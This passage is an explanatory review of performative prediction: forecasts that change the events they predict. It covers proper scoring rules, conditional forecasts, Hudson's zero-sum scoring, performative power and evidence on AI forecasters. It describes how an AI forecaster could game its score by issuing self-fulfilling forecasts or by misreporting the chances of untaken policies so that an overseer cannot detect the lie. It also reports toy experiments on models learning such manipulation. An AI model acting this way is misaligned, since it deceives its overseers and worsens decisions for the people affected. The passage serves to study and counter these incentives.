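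This assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. If p is the forecast and q is the actual chance, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is 50%. Normally the forecaster can reduce only the first part. But if q depends on p, the forecaster can also reduce the second part by moving q towards 0% or 100%.

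The bank example shows how much difference this can make:

| Forecast of a bank run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster that gives a run a probability of 100% gets the best score. This forecast is not quite correct, but it makes a run so likely that its error is lower than any correct forecast's. The scoring rule also gives the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% the same score, because the score does not depend on whether the event is good or bad.

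Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only correct forecast scores worse than some other forecast. This can happen even if the event's probability changes by less than the forecast does. For example, suppose that 40% is the only correct forecast, and that each ten-point drop in the forecast lowers the chance of the event by five points. A forecast of 0% then leads to a 20% chance and an expected squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never exactly correct.

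They then ran simulations with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen reaction to forecasts. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. A forecast would be this far off if it put one outcome about seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The simulations assumed a simple linear reaction, so they do not show how large the errors would be in practice.

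When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but its penalties must vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and only a few cents near another. Such a rule could still favour either the lowest or the highest of several correct forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

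The problem arises only if something leads the forecaster to favour forecasts that influence events. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests several ways this could happen with an AI system. The system might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour systems whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. A system trained only on historical data might also start using its influence after deployment.

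Repeated retraining, described earlier, would remove this incentive because it fits each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the previous one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this process leads to a correct forecast under suitable conditions, but the starting point may determine which correct forecast it reaches. In the bank example, a system that starts at 30% and keeps replacing its forecast with the actual chance would move down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% would move up to 90%.

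### Forecasts that depend on the action taken

A forecaster could instead predict what would happen under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a government introduces social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and that distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it would be correct whatever the government decides.

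This works if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, and if nothing else affects both the decision and infections. It could fail if people read the forecast and stayed at home without waiting for the government. The forecaster would then also need separate predictions for different kinds of public behaviour. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which factors can affect which others, we can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only when the listed actions account for all of the forecast's influence.

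Conditional forecasts create another problem because no one observes the outcomes of actions not taken. A forecaster can exploit this by misreporting what those actions would achieve. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a government must choose between policy A, which has a 50% chance of success, and policy B, which has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the government chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25.

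The forecaster could instead claim that A has only a 20% chance. The government would then choose B, and the forecaster's honest prediction for B would have an expected error of 0.19. The original example uses a logarithmic score, which creates the same incentive. An overseer would find the forecasts for B perfectly calibrated and would never see outcomes that could disprove the forecast for A. The government's success rate would be half what it could have been.

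Othman and Sandholm proved that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a government that always picks the policy with the best forecast cannot be sure of getting the best policy. The government could sometimes choose at random, giving every policy some chance, so that the forecaster would risk a bad score for any false prediction. But it would then sometimes have to carry out policies it expected to fail. It could also reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen policy turned out, but this requires putting a value on every outcome. Boeken and colleagues show how to combine such a reward with a strictly proper score so that only correct forecasts get the best result.

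They also propose scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and actual probabilities. For squared error, this estimates only the first part of the formula above, (p − q)², so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. If there were two independent outcomes under the same forecast, the product of their errors would give such an estimate. But a national epidemic provides only one outcome, and runs on two banks are unlikely to be independent.

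### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract from each forecaster's score the average of the others' scores. The adjusted scores always add up to zero. A policy with a more predictable outcome helps every forecaster equally, so none of them gains by steering the government towards it.

Suppose the government considers the most favourable forecast it receives for each policy, then chooses the policy that looks best. The second forecaster is honest, and higher scores are better:

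| First forecaster's report | Policy chosen | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Claims A has a 20% chance | A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Claims B has a 60% chance | B | −0.12 | +0.12 |

If both forecasters claimed that A had a 20% chance, the government would choose B and both would score zero. They would lose nothing by lying together. But either could score 0.09 by telling the truth about A while the other lied, so the joint lie would not be an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

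Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the government chooses the best policy and all the forecasters report that policy's chances honestly. He also proves that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other policies, but an equilibrium may still include some false predictions about them.

The main assumption is that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters make honest mistakes, and a government that acts on the most favourable forecast is especially vulnerable to them. If one forecaster mistakenly believed that B had a 60% chance, the government would choose B. Averaging the two forecasts for B would give 42.5%, and the government would choose A, the correct option. Hudson shows that averaging also works in theory with two forecasters, if the government's preferences meet a standard condition on how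 it weighs risks. With more than two, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others, so the proof for averaging covers only equilibria in which no group of forecasters could gain by changing its reports together.

A stricter rule requires the government to choose a policy on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, which makes them honest about every policy. In theory they never disagree, so the government still gets the best policy. But real forecasters could honestly disagree about a terrible policy, and the government might then have to adopt it.

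Hudson also tested zero-sum scoring by training models in a toy environment. The models did not learn to manipulate decisions, even when the environment rewarded manipulation. When models had already learned to manipulate, zero-sum training reduced this behaviour faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results support the theory but do not show how well the method would work with large AI systems that have different information.

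### Measuring the power to steer

The harm from these incentives depends partly on how much a forecast can change the event. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that if changing the forecast by ten percentage points moves the actual chance by at most one point, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most five points.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a more general measure of how far a firm can steer people. They define performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a firm could cause by choosing among its available actions:

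P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data, such as how long they spend watching videos, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. The function "dist" measures the difference between the two, and E is the expected value.

An overseer can find a minimum for the firm's power without knowing how the firm's model works or what the firm wants. The effect of any one action gives such a minimum, because the definition uses the action with the largest effect. In the bank example, changing the newspaper's forecast from 3% to 100% raises the chance of a run from about 8% to 95%. If the newspaper currently forecasts 3%, its power over that chance is therefore at least about 86 percentage points.

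One proposed way to estimate a platform's power is to measure how an item's position on the screen affects clicks. Suppose that moving a search advertisement up one place adds 0.0048 clicks per impression (each time someone sees it) to a base of 0.0233, an increase of about 21%. If the platform could make this change for everyone, its power over clicks per impression would be at least 0.0048. It might be larger, because the platform could also change the wording or hide competing results.

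Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power sets an upper limit on how much it can improve its predictions by steering people instead of learning from existing data. In their model, a monopoly can have a lot of power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce their power to zero. The measure does not show whether a firm uses its power or whether the resulting changes are harmful, so an overseer would still need to look at the outcomes.

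### Evidence about forecasts by AI systems

Most research on these incentives consists of theorems and simulations, so it does not establish that AI forecasts have changed real events. The evidence that such forecasts can be accurate enough to act on is more direct. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict results from studies' preregistered plans. The test covered 3,068 estimated effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models did substantially better than predicting no effect or using the average effect from other papers, and their stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should.

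Vivalt argues that these forecasts could inform policy, but the study measured only how accurate they were and did not test their influence. If a ministry cancelled a programme because a model predicted it would fail, nobody would learn whether the prediction was right.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It lists among the limitations of current methods that forecasts tend to shape what they predict. For example, a forecast of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds up progress. The paper recommends asking how the forecast would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. The answers would be more useful to governments than a single date, but most will remain untested because only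 one set of choices will be made.

A forecaster that covers many similar events could measure its influence by publishing some forecasts and keeping others sealed, much like a holdout. Suppose a health agency made forecasts for 200 districts and published a randomly chosen 100 of them. If surges occurred in 50 of the sealed districts and 35 of the published ones, publication would seem to have prevented about 15 surges. The standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points, so this would be moderately strong evidence. People in the sealed districts might read their neighbours' forecasts, which would make the effect look smaller. A forecaster could not use this method for a national election or a single bank, because everyone would see the same forecast.
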